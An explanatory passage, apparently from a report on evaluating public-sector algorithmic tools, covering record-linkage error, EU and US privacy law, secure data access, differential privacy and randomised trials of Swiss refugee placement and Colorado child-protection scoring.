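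Linkage errors can bias a comparison even when people are randomly assigned, because whether a person's records link can depend on what happens after assignment. If a tool helps people find work in other cities, more of them will change postcode, and the linkage will miss some of the people it helped. Caseworkers who have the tool may also fill in forms more carefully, which makes their clients easier to match. Collecting identifying details before assignment, in the same way for everyone, and using each person's past addresses both help.

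Linkage failure biases the comparison less when it is equally common in both groups. If the linkage finds 90 per cent of patients in each group, true rates of 10 and 8 per cent become 9 and 7.2 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. Links to the wrong person usually shrink the gap too, because a stranger's hospital visits are unrelated to the tool.

Researchers should compare match rates between the assignment groups, and by sex, age, country of birth and risk score. They need to make the comparison in a register that ought to contain everyone, such as a population register, because a low match rate with hospital records could just mean that a group is healthy. Equal overall rates are reassuring, but sick people could still be matched less often in one group than in the other.

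Reviewers can estimate the rate of linkage errors by checking a random sample of record pairs by hand. They should check rejected pairs as well as accepted ones, without knowing anyone's assignment group or outcome. If 10 of 500 accepted pairs are wrong, about 2 per cent of the links are false. Where some records have an identity number in both files, the team can also hide the number, match those records by name, and then use the number to count how many links are correct.

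Finally, researchers can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the study with stricter and looser thresholds for matching records and calculating how much linkage error it would take to explain the result. Suppose they find hospital stays for 9 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of the other. The true rates would be equal if the linkage caught 90 per cent of the patients in the first group but only 80 per cent in the second. If the checks suggest that the linkage rates differ by only one or two points, linkage error is unlikely to explain the whole difference in hospital stays.

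## Privacy law and secure access to linked records

Before university researchers can link a job centre's exposure records to its clients' tax and hospital files, someone has to find a legal ground for using each register, and the bodies that hold the registers usually have to agree. This can take many months, so researchers should start before the tool is introduced.

### Legal grounds in the European Union

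The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about identifiable people. Two principles in its Article 5 seem to rule out long-run studies. Purpose limitation prohibits an organisation from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, and storage limitation prohibits it from keeping them in identifiable form for longer than it needs them.

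Both principles make an exception for research and statistics. Such reuse counts as compatible with the original purpose, and organisations may keep the data for longer if they use them solely for research, statistics or public archives, with suitable safeguards. A job centre could therefore keep exposure records from 2028 until the ten-year outcomes arrive in 2039, long after the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. But its caseworkers could not keep looking up old clients in the archive, because the centre would then be keeping the records for more than research.

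Compatible reuse still needs a legal basis under Article 6. A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests", but a public authority can't do so when carrying out its tasks, so it must normally rely on a task the law gives it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published draft guidance in April 2026. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* advise that researchers can often rely on the legal basis used for the original collection.

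Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from using data on health, ethnicity and other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. The research exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it and includes specific safeguards. The same study may therefore be lawful without consent in one country but not in another. Article 10 places a similar restriction on criminal records, which affects studies of bail.

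Article 89 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* requires researchers to use no more personal data than they need, and to use anonymous data if that is enough for the research. Linked studies generally need to follow individuals, so the usual safeguard is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and identity numbers with codes. National law may limit people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use, if exercising these rights would seriously impair the research.

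An agency evaluating its own tool may not qualify for any of this, because its work may not count as research. The EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) lists six factors that make an activity research: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute to science. It contrasts research with "purely an internal data analytics exercise". A job centre that hires independent researchers and publishes both the plan and the results has a much better claim to be doing research than one that wants a dashboard for internal use.

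### When coded records are still personal data

Lawyers have long argued about whether pseudonymised records are still personal data when held by a researcher who doesn't have the key to the codes. The EU's highest court addressed this in September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The board had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments, then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) established that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who really cannot identify the people.

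However, the court held that the board should have told people about the transfer when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. An agency that plans to pass records to researchers should therefore say so in its privacy notice from the start.

The ruling probably helps register researchers less than they might hope. A former colleague could recognise a woman from a linked file showing her year of birth, her town, the month she lost her job and the dates of her two hospital stays. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and postcode alone were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. A later estimate by Philippe Golle put the figure at 63 per cent. Researchers are therefore safer treating linked records as personal data.

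### The Norwegian welfare agency

Norway's welfare agency, NAV, found that a legal basis for one use of records may not cover another. When someone has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, NAV must hold a meeting with that person, the employer and the doctor, unless it is clearly unnecessary. Caseworkers have to decide in week 17 whether to call the meeting, so NAV built a model to predict who would still be on leave in week 26. It then took the model to a "sandbox" run by Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, which uses it to work through legal questions with organisations. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

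Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) distinguishes between using the model and developing it. The laws on sick leave probably allow a caseworker to use it on the file of a person whose case NAV has to decide. Developing the model required diagnoses, past absences and doctors' written comments for many people who were no longer on sick leave. The same laws let NAV collect information to decide whether a particular person needed a meeting, but Datatilsynet doubted that they were clear enough to cover training a model on other people's information. Without a lawful basis for development, NAV couldn't use the finished model either.

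To check the model for discrimination, NAV could more easily justify using information already in the model than bringing in new information, such as ethnicity. Using new information would need its own legal assessment, even though the purpose was to protect people. Datatilsynet wanted parliament to provide a clear legal basis for developing such models. Its conclusions were guidance for NAV, not a binding decision.

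Looking up the same people's earnings five years later would be another use of the records. The GDPR's research provisions might well allow it, but NAV would have to establish that separately. An agency planning a long-run study should list every use of the records in advance, including training, daily operation, fairness checks and follow-up, and find a legal basis for each.

### Changes on the way

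The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would define scientific research in the regulation for the first time. Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the proposed definition includes research that also serves a commercial interest. The two members of the European Parliament leading the work have since put forward opposing versions, one modelled on the OECD's broad definition of research and development and the other restricted to independent work in the public interest. The second could make it difficult for a software supplier to study the effects of its own tool.

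The Digital Omnibus would also confirm that researchers don't need to test whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one, and would create a limited exemption from the duty to inform people, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) support a common definition of research. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November on behalf of research funders, calls for defining research by its methods rather than its likelihood of leading to innovation.

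The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have taken many coded files outside the law. Member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations cannot start until Parliament agrees on its own position. For now, researchers should plan under the existing rules.

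For medical studies, the European Health Data Space will matter more. This EU regulation, which became law in March 2025, will give researchers a common way to apply for health records across the EU. According to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), the Commission has to adopt the detailed rules by March 2027, access to most health data starts in March 2029, and access to genetic and clinical trial data follows in March 2031. Researchers will need a permit but not each patient's consent, though patients can opt out, as *The European Health Data Space* (de Barros, 2024) explained before the regulation was adopted. The regulation is unlikely to open tax or school registers, so a study of how a diagnostic tool affects patients' later earnings will still depend on national law.

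### Consent and opt-outs

Asking everyone for consent works badly for register studies because some people have died or moved, and those who answer tend to differ from those who don't. Ethics committees can therefore waive consent. In the United States, the main conditions are that the research poses minimal risk, that it would be impracticable without a waiver and that the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. The Swiss trial of refugee placement described in the next section had a consent waiver.

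An opt-out loses fewer people than asking for consent but can still bias the results. About one patient in twenty in England has opted out of the use of their health records for research and planning. The number can jump suddenly, as it did in June 2021, when more than a million people opted out after the government announced plans to collect family doctors' records centrally.

If people opt out before random assignment, the comparison is fair, though the result may not apply to those who left. Opting out after assignment can bias the comparison. Suppose a tool has no effect, and 500 of the 1,000 jobseekers in each group are in work three years later. Caseworkers tell only the group assigned to the tool that a model scored them, and 100 of that group opt out, of whom 80 are out of work. Researchers then see 480 of the remaining 900 in work, or 53.3 per cent, against 50 per cent in the other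 group. The tool appears to have raised employment by 3.3 percentage points.

The best protection is to give both groups the same notice and collect opt-outs before the lottery. Researchers should also report how many people opted out in each group and calculate the results for the extreme cases. If all 100 missing people were out of work, the first group's employment rate would be 48 per cent, and if all were in work it would be 58 per cent. That range is 10 points wide, which makes the 3.3-point gain look much less convincing.

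### Where researchers may work

Approved researchers usually analyse personal records in a secure research environment, a controlled computer system, rather than receiving a copy of the data. Only checked results may leave the system.

In the Nordic countries, researchers generally log in from their own offices to servers at the national statistics office. Statistics Denmark removes the identity numbers and gives each project only the variables it needs, and researchers cannot download records about individuals. Statistics Sweden runs a similar system. Norway also has a service, microdata.no, that lets people run analyses without seeing individual records. Because the statistics offices already hold many of the registers, adding a job centre's exposure records can be fairly simple once the researchers have permission.

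Britain organises access around the Five Safes, a checklist that the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s and that several other countries have adopted. The table shows how it applies to the job-centre study.

| Part | Question | Answer in the job-centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data? | A panel approves a study of the score's effect on employment |
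| Safe people | Will the researchers handle the data properly? | They take a course and sign an agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse? | They work on a server with no internet access or downloads |
| Safe data | How easily could someone recognise a person? | The file has codes for names and gives only the year of birth |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | Trained staff check every table |

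The five parts work together, so strict controls on the setting can justify access to more detailed data. The weakness of the British system is the number of separate approvals. The Digital Economy Act 2017 gives many public bodies the power to share de-identified data with accredited researchers, but this power doesn't cover health services. A study that joins benefit records to hospital records therefore needs approval from different bodies under different rules.

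The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and the rules depend on the register. Separate federal laws protect tax returns, school records and medical records. Data that federal agencies collect for statistics under a promise of confidentiality may not be used to make decisions about individuals. Approved researchers can study many of these data in secure centres run with the Census Bureau, and since 2022 they have been able to apply to the main statistical agencies through one website. For state records, such as wages reported for unemployment insurance, researchers often have to negotiate with each state.

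### The American dispute over combining records

In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with each other so they could find waste and fraud. That year, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, sought access to Social Security records. A federal judge restricted their access, but in June the Supreme Court let them have it while the case continued. In January 2026, the Justice Department acknowledged in court that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

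In a second dispute, the tax authority agreed in April 2025 to give immigration officials the addresses of certain people they wanted to deport. One federal judge declined to block the agreement in May, but another halted the transfers in November. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns after officials had assured them for years that the information would stay confidential.

Researchers may link the same records as enforcement officials, but to compare groups rather than to find particular people. A research system should therefore receive records from an agency but never send information about individuals back to it. If a researcher notices that a client seems to have hidden some income, the job centre should not be told.

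These disputes could also damage the data. If people stop filing tax returns or going to public clinics because they fear deportation, they disappear from the registers. Researchers would then count some of them as unemployed or healthy.

### Checking results before they leave

A published table can reveal private information even if it contains no names. If it shows that all three women over 60 in a small town who took a course later went to hospital for depression, anyone who knows one of them can learn why she was there. Operators of secure environments therefore set a minimum number of people for each cell in a table, often between 3 and 10. The American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, does not allow researchers to publish counts from 1 to 10.

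Hiding a small cell isn't always enough. If a row totals 40 and its only other cell contains 37, the hidden number is 3, so the researcher has to hide a second cell or merge categories. Two tables can also reveal a person's outcome when compared. If one covers all 212 clients of an office and the other covers the 211 who stayed in the country, subtracting the second from the first reveals the outcome of the client who left. Checkers need to know what a project has already published, but they may still miss an overlap with another project.

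Averages and regression results are usually safer to release because each combines many people. But a maximum salary belongs to one person, and an average for four people isn't much safer. Researchers can save time by planning broad categories from the start.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy replaces the checker's judgement with a mathematical guarantee. A computer adds random noise to each result, so that nobody can tell from the result whether any particular person was in the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person, M the procedure that produces the noisy result, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

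P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with a smaller ε giving more privacy and more noise. At an ε of 0.5, e^ε is 1.65, so adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

Adding or removing a person changes a count by at most 1, so the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8 people, whatever the size of the group. The table shows how this noise affects the percentage of people in work, if the true figure is 50 per cent and the size of the group is public. The last column shows the chance variation that a study of that size already has.

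| People in the group | Standard deviation of the privacy noise | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| 100 | 2.8 percentage points | 5.0 percentage points |
| 30 | 9.4 percentage points | 9.1 percentage points |

In the job-centre trial, with 1,000 people in each group, the noise would hardly affect the comparison. In a group of 30, the noise is about as large as the chance variation, so researchers would need about 50 people to get the precision that 30 would give without it. The noise therefore reduces precision most for small minorities, whose results are already the least certain.

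Publishing more results also weakens the guarantee, because the epsilons add up. Twenty outcomes for the same people at 0.5 each total 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Keeping the total at 0.5 would leave 0.025 for each outcome. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 57 people, or 5.7 percentage points in a group of 1,000, which is larger than the 4-point effect in the example. Register researchers typically run hundreds of analyses, so differential privacy suits a few planned tables better than exploratory work. This is another good reason to name one main outcome in advance.

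### Joining records without showing them

The team that matches the records normally sees names or identity numbers. If the agencies won't allow that, each can first turn its identity numbers into codes, using the same formula and secret key. The matching team compares the codes without having the key. The key is essential because, if the codes depended only on the formula, anyone who knew it could run every possible ten-digit number through it and see which number produced each code.

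Matching records by coded identifiers works well for exact numbers but badly for names, because changing one letter changes the whole code. One solution is to split each name into pairs of letters and code the pairs. With a marker at each end, "Smith" and "Smyth" both have six pairs and share four of them. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names, which here is 8/12, or 0.67. This method can match misspelt names, but common names produce common patterns, which an attacker may be able to decode.

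Secure multi-party computation goes further by letting researchers analyse the joined records without anyone seeing them. It starts by splitting each number into random shares. Suppose two people earn 30,000 and 20,000 euros, and three organisations each run a server. All sums keep only the last five digits, so 230,000 becomes 30,000.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum, last five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
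| First salary | 71,204 | 95,310 | 63,486 | 30,000 |
| Second salary | 12,345 | 48,901 | 58,754 | 20,000 |
| Both added | 83,549 | 44,211 | 22,240 | 50,000 |

Each server receives only random-looking numbers, but it can add its two shares to get a share of the total. Multiplying numbers or comparing identity codes takes more steps, in which the servers exchange more random-looking messages, so the method is much slower than ordinary analysis.

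In 2015, Estonian researchers linked tax and education records to find out whether students were failing to graduate on time because they had jobs, a particular worry in computing courses. The tax authority held the earnings data and the education ministry the study records, and the law made it hard to combine them. Each body split its records into shares on its own computers before sending the shares to three servers, run by two state IT agencies and the company Cybernetica, which had developed the software. The servers joined about 10 million tax records to half a million education records, and statisticians at the Estonian Center of Applied Research received only the combined results. They found no clear link between working and graduating late. Under the law that applied before the GDPR, the data protection inspectorate concluded that the study did not need a permit to process personal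 data.

The same approach could join a job centre's scores to tax records, but it has drawbacks. The three operators must not pool their shares, and the final tables still need checking, because even a correct average reveals too much if it covers only two people. Statisticians also can't look through the records for mistakes, such as a salary with an extra zero, so they have to rely on automatic checks, which may miss errors they didn't anticipate.

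### How strict the limits should be

The strongest reason for tighter limits is that governments can use data for new purposes after people have handed it over. In 2015, England's education department agreed to give the Home Office details of up to 1,500 pupils a month for immigration enforcement. Schools had collected those details to run their services, and parents could hardly have refused to enrol their children. People who depend on benefits, public housing or child protection services also appear in more registers than wealthier people. They therefore face more risk if a linked file leaks, or if a new government changes the law to use the file against them, which a secure server can't prevent.

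But privacy restrictions can hide harm to the people they are meant to protect. Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, tried to predict child abuse and neglect from the insurance claims of poor children in New York State. They used only claims because, they explain, privacy restrictions prevent hospitals from using tools that need links to outside records. In a sample of 50,515 children, those with a diagnosis code for suspected or confirmed abuse or neglect were about three times as likely as the others to die within five years. Without child protection records, the researchers couldn't tell whether doctors had failed to report these children or the authorities had known about them and done too little.

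The model performed poorly. The paper reports that it flagged 98.5 per cent of the children with such a code and correctly cleared only 9.5 per cent of the others. Those rates imply an accuracy of about a third in this sample, but the paper gives 75 per cent. Swapping the two rates gives exactly 75 per cent, so the paper may have switched their labels. If so, the model missed about nine in ten of the children it was supposed to find. Either way, hospitals shouldn't use it. Pac and colleagues recommend linking the claims to child protection reports. Without those links, they could not estimate whether intervening helped or harmed the children.

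Most abuses of linked records come from using them against individuals, while a study of a tool's effects only needs to compare groups. A legal ban on sending research data back to officials, with real penalties, would therefore protect most people more than making every study harder to approve. Linked files could still leak, which is a reason to keep them small and delete them when the study ends. Refusing access can also do harm. If a child protection tool is sending investigators to the wrong families, and nobody may link its scores to hospital records, the agency can go on using it for years without finding out.

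## Randomised trials: refugee placement in Switzerland and child protection in Colorado

The strongest way to measure a tool's long-run effects is to assign it to cases by lottery and later look up the outcomes in registers. A lottery makes the cases with and without the tool alike on average in all respects, even those that registers don't record, such as how badly someone wants a job. Statistical adjustment of existing records can't guarantee that.

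Long trials tend to lose participants, and registers help with this too. A man who has moved twice and changed his phone number won't answer a questionnaire, but his employer still reports his wages. The employer doesn't know about the trial, so the reports should be equally accurate for both groups. Researchers can also measure outcomes ten years later without having to find anybody, provided someone kept the list of who was in which group.

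### What the lottery should assign

| Unit | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The decision concerns one person | The same official handles cases with and without the tool, and may carry habits from one to the other |
| Household | The decision affects a whole family | Families split up and re-form, so researchers need a rule for who belongs where |
| Official | The tool changes how officials work | There are far fewer officials than clients, so chance differences between the groups are larger |
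| Day or shift | Staff can't easily switch the tool on and off between cases | Someone who comes back on another day may land in the other group |

The breast-screening and college placement trials in later sections randomised individuals. Randomising individual children would make little sense in child protection, because social workers decide whether to visit a whole household, and one child's score would influence what happens to their siblings.

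Randomising by day is a particular problem for long-run studies. If a tool is switched on or off at random each day, a family reported twice in a year has a 50 per cent chance of getting the tool the second time, whether or not it had the tool the first time. The trial therefore measures only the effect of having the tool for the first report. Grimon and Mills explain that an earlier trial of a similar child protection tool worked this way, with a new draw for each team and day. In their own trial in Colorado, each household kept its original assignment if it was reported again. This mattered because the average child in the trial appeared in 2.2 reports.

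### How the Swiss trial worked

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration decides which of the country's 26 cantons a refugee will live in. Refugees generally have no choice, and few move later. GeoMatch, a tool developed by researchers at Stanford and ETH Zurich, recommends the canton. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (September 2026), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reported on the first randomised trial of this kind of matching.

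GeoMatch has a separate model for each canton, which predicts how much of the first three years a refugee would spend employed there. The models use sex, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. They can't use education, past jobs or knowledge of German or French, because the migration register doesn't record them. A second program then picks a canton, aiming to maximise total employment across all refugees. Because families arrive one at a time, it simulates likely future arrivals and tries to save scarce places for those who will need them most.

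Between January 2020 and June 2023, placement officers entered each eligible family or single refugee into the system, and a computer randomly assigned them to one of two groups. Half got GeoMatch's recommendation, and the other half got a canton picked at random from those with a free place, roughly as the secretariat had done before. The screen looked the same in both cases, so neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had been used.

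The two groups also had separate but identical quotas of places, so that the algorithm could not appear to raise employment by taking more of the places in strong cantons. Suppose a strong canton and a weak canton each have 100 places, and that 60 per cent of refugees find work in the first and 40 per cent in the second, whoever they are. If both groups drew on the same places, the algorithm could send its 100 refugees to the strong canton and leave the weak one to the comparison group. The trial would show a gain of 20 percentage points, although 100 of the 200 refugees would have found work under any arrangement. With identical quotas, each group gets 50 places in each canton, so this false gain disappears and any real gain has to come from sending different people to the same places.

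The secretariat also applied the quotas to groups of nationalities, so GeoMatch couldn't, for example, send more Afghans to a canton where Afghans did well. Splitting the places also left GeoMatch with only half of them to assign. Both restrictions probably reduced the gain.

Officers placed refugees in the canton shown on the screen in about 97 per cent of cases in both groups. Many of the exceptions were for family ties or medical needs. This level of compliance is excellent for a trial, but it means officers accepted a randomly drawn canton as readily as one chosen by the models. Bansak and colleagues conclude that predictive tools can improve decisions when they support officials rather than replace them. But officers changed so few placements that the trial was close to a test of the algorithm deciding alone.

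### What happened to the refugees

The analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete three-year records, which included 2,156 adults. Just over half of the adults came from Afghanistan and a quarter from Turkey, and 84 per cent were men. After three years, about 2.5 per cent of adults in the comparison group and 2.3 per cent in the GeoMatch group had dropped out of the register, apparently mostly because they had left the country. A postal survey of refugees would probably lose more than ten times as many.

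Adults in the comparison group were employed for about 8.0 of their first 36 months (22.3 per cent). Adults in the GeoMatch group were employed for about 8.8 months, a gain of 2.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points and barely excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the gain was 1.95 points and the interval included zero. GeoMatch probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

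The 2.2-point effect is an intention-to-treat estimate. In the treatment group, 96.5 per cent of families went to the canton that GeoMatch picked, while 8.5 per cent of the comparison group went by chance to the canton it would have picked. Dividing 2.2 by 0.88, the difference between these shares, gives a complier effect of 2.5 points.

For the first year, the two groups had almost the same employment rates, so a twelve-month evaluation would have shown almost no effect. Hardly anyone in either group was working, since refugees spend much of that time learning the language and looking for a first job. The GeoMatch group then moved ahead, and by month 36 its share of families with at least one adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher.

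| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference, in percentage points (95 per cent interval) | Specified in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.33) | Yes, as the main outcome |
| Any adult worked at some point in three years | 60.9% | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) | Yes |
| Any adult in work in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) | No |
| Any adult held one job for six months or more | 40.2% | +5.6 (1.5 to 9.6) | No |
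| Any adult had an open-ended contract after three years | 34.7% | +4.5 (0.5 to 8.4) | No |
| Share of months in work, families placed in 2022 and 2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) | No |

The researchers had not specified any of the most impressive results in their plan. They registered it in March 2023, more than three years after the trial began but before they received the linked employment records. The month-36 result is less suspicious than most unplanned results because it uses the same monthly data as the main outcome, and the researchers show the whole curve, so readers can see that they didn't pick one lucky month. Still, the main outcome deserves the most weight, and its result is weaker than the one at month 36.

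The pandemic arrived two months after the trial started. The researchers found no clear effect on months in work for families placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The difference between the two periods is uncertain (p = 0.039, or 0.070 without adjusting for the families' characteristics). Bansak and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. GeoMatch was trained on data from years when restaurants and hotels, which employ many refugees, were open. The developers retrained it about every three months, but they used three-year outcomes, so the training data couldn't reflect the pandemic until much later. Among the cantons GeoMatch ranked highly, a better rank did not mean more work for the families placed in the pandemic years.

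The figures for month 36 don't fit this explanation as well. The gain in that month was 5.5 points for the later families and 5.2 points for everyone, which implies about 4.7 points for those placed in 2020 and 2021. Perhaps GeoMatch had matched them to suitable cantons, but jobs only became available once the restrictions ended. With just 788 cases from those two years, it is hard to tell.

Even a small gain may be worthwhile, because the government has to place refugees somewhere and the tool is cheap to run. Bansak and colleagues value an extra month of work at 1,950 Swiss francs to the government, in saved benefits and additional taxes and contributions. With 0.70 extra months of work per adult, the government would save about 1,300 francs per adult after 50 francs of running costs, excluding the cost of developing the software. The confidence interval for individual adults includes values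 from no saving to about 2,800 francs.

### Why the earlier estimates were higher

Before this trial, the evidence for refugee matching came from backtests, in which researchers apply an algorithm to past refugees and estimate how they would have done in the places it picks. In the original Swiss backtest, published in 2018, predicted employment in the third year rose from 15 to 26 per cent, or 11 points. The closest measure in the trial, individual employment in month 36, showed a gain of 4.6 points, a little over two fifths of the predicted gain.

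Much of the shortfall arose because the algorithm worked under easier conditions in the backtest. There it could place a whole year's arrivals at once and had no nationality quotas, so it could send French speakers to French-speaking cantons. Earlier Swiss research found that living in a region whose language they speak more than doubles refugees' employment over five years. The algorithm also had more information about each person in the backtest.

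Backtests can also overstate the benefit because of the winner's curse. Suppose a refugee has a 30 per cent chance of finding work in each of the 26 cantons, and the predictions for him have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The algorithm picks the canton with the highest prediction, which will be about 36 per cent on average. If researchers then use the same predictions to estimate the benefit, they will report a gain of about 6 points when the true gain is zero.

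*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that this can happen in practice. The paper simulates refugee placement in the United States so that no placement policy can change the average employment rate. The models, trained on random past placements, were accurate and well calibrated, but every evaluation that relied on their predictions reported a gain.

The GeoMatch team replied in May with Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They returned to the American records behind the 2018 study and looked at refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. They gave more weight to those who went to rarely used places, so that the group would represent everyone. This method uses real outcomes, so it avoids the curse, but few refugees qualify and the results are imprecise.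 The original method gave a gain of 13.2 points. On the same data, the alternatives, some of which combined real outcomes with predictions, gave gains of about 10 to 21 points, though some intervals included zero. On newer data, the estimate from real outcomes alone was 4.3 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

The team found no sign that the curse had inflated its American estimates, but the intervals are too wide to rule out substantial inflation. The Swiss trial is better evidence. For families placed in 2022 and 2023, the version of GeoMatch in use predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months worked, and the actual gain was 3.9. It had also predicted a gain for the pandemic years, but none appeared on that measure, and no backtest on data from before 2020 could have revealed this.

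### The Dutch critique

The Immigration Policy Lab, the university group behind GeoMatch, has also worked with the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers (J-PAL, *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration*). The Dutch version matches refugees to 35 labour market regions. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) examined government documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They argue that the tool puts total employment ahead of individual opportunities, risks discriminating by ethnicity, sex or marital status, and makes it harder for refugees and reception officers to contest a placement. They also dispute official claims that it is effective, and want the government to reconsider using it until it has dealt with these concerns.

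Their article came out in January, eight months before the Swiss results. The rise in employment in the trial answers the doubt about effectiveness, at least for Switzerland. The results are also mildly reassuring about the people who do worst. Among families placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4 per cent of the GeoMatch group had no work in three years, compared with 39.0 per cent of the comparison group.

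However, total employment can rise while some refugees do worse. The algorithm might send a mechanic to a mountain canton, even though he could have found a job in Zurich, because another refugee would gain more from the Zurich place. The trial compares the groups' overall results, so it can't measure how many refugees gained or lost.

The trial can't settle the question of discrimination either. Only about 350 of the adults were women, too few to show reliably whether the tool helped them, and whether a government should use someone's sex or marital status to decide where she lives is a legal and moral question. The trial also can't measure any harm refugees might suffer from having no say in where they live. Swiss officials don't normally ask refugees for their preferences, so the comparison group would suffer that harm as much as the GeoMatch group.

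The migration register doesn't record wages or whether refugees made friends or felt at home, so the results leave out any effects on these. MZES, a social research centre in Mannheim, describes simulations of German placements that examine whether optimising for jobs could harm social integration. GeoMatch may also have helped some refugees get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other refugees in the same canton, in which case the country gained less than the comparison suggests.

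### The lottery in Colorado

In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of child abuse and neglect. They send an investigator to about 30 per cent of the families. Many of the rest never learn that anyone reported them. The tool gives each child a foster care prediction score from 1 to 20, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. One worker reads the new allegation aloud, another looks up the score, and the team talks until it agrees.

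The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The screen showed no score for families in the comparison group. The workers knew about the trial, so, unlike the Swiss officers, they could tell which group a family was in. They recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

Because many families had complicated living arrangements, the researchers assigned each mother to a group and put her children in the same group. The organisation running the lottery overwrote some early assignments by mistake, and the researchers had to drop 238 children whose original group was unknown. An attempted repair in March 2021 moved 80 children from the comparison group to the tool group.

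The repair also caused a subtler problem for children with no mother on file. The system now drew lots for each of these children separately, but if any sibling drew the tool, all of them got it. Three siblings could stay in the comparison group only if all three drew the comparison group, a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½). Large families were therefore overrepresented in the tool group. The lottery was still fair among families of the same size, and the researchers knew exactly how the software had made each assignment, so they could correct for this by adjusting for the number of siblings.

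### Fewer injuries, with a short follow-up

Grimon and Mills linked the children to inpatient and emergency records from hospitals across the state. In the February 2026 version of their paper, access to the tool reduced their index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) and the number of hospital visits for injuries by 21 per cent (p = 0.068). In the January 2025 version, the estimated fall in injuries was 29 per cent. The breakdown of the index from that earlier version is as follows.

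| Hospital visits per 100 children | Comparison group | Difference with the tool (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits | 66 | −10 (−21 to +1) |
| Visits for injuries | 21 | −6 (−11 to −1) |
| Avoidable emergency visits, for example for untreated asthma | 17 | −2 (−6 to +2) |
| Injuries from assault or self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.2) |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 (−1.0 to +0.7) |

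All five outcomes moved in the right direction, but only the fall in injuries was statistically clear. Diagnosed maltreatment, the most direct measure of what the agency is trying to prevent, was too rare to tell whether it had changed. Parents who fear another report might avoid taking a child to hospital, which would look like an improvement. To check for this, the researchers looked at visits for cancer and COVID-19, which better investigation decisions should not affect, and found no change.

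The estimate for injuries probably fell because the researchers changed the sample. In 2025 they used only the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year, so that each had at least eight months of hospital records. The 2026 version reports effects on harm for all 4,681. The extra 1,250 children entered in the last few months, and some had only three months of records. The county also gave workers the scores for every family as soon as the trial ended, so if a child in the comparison group was reported again in April 2022, workers saw that family's score too. The shorter records and the wider access to scores would both make the groups more alike.

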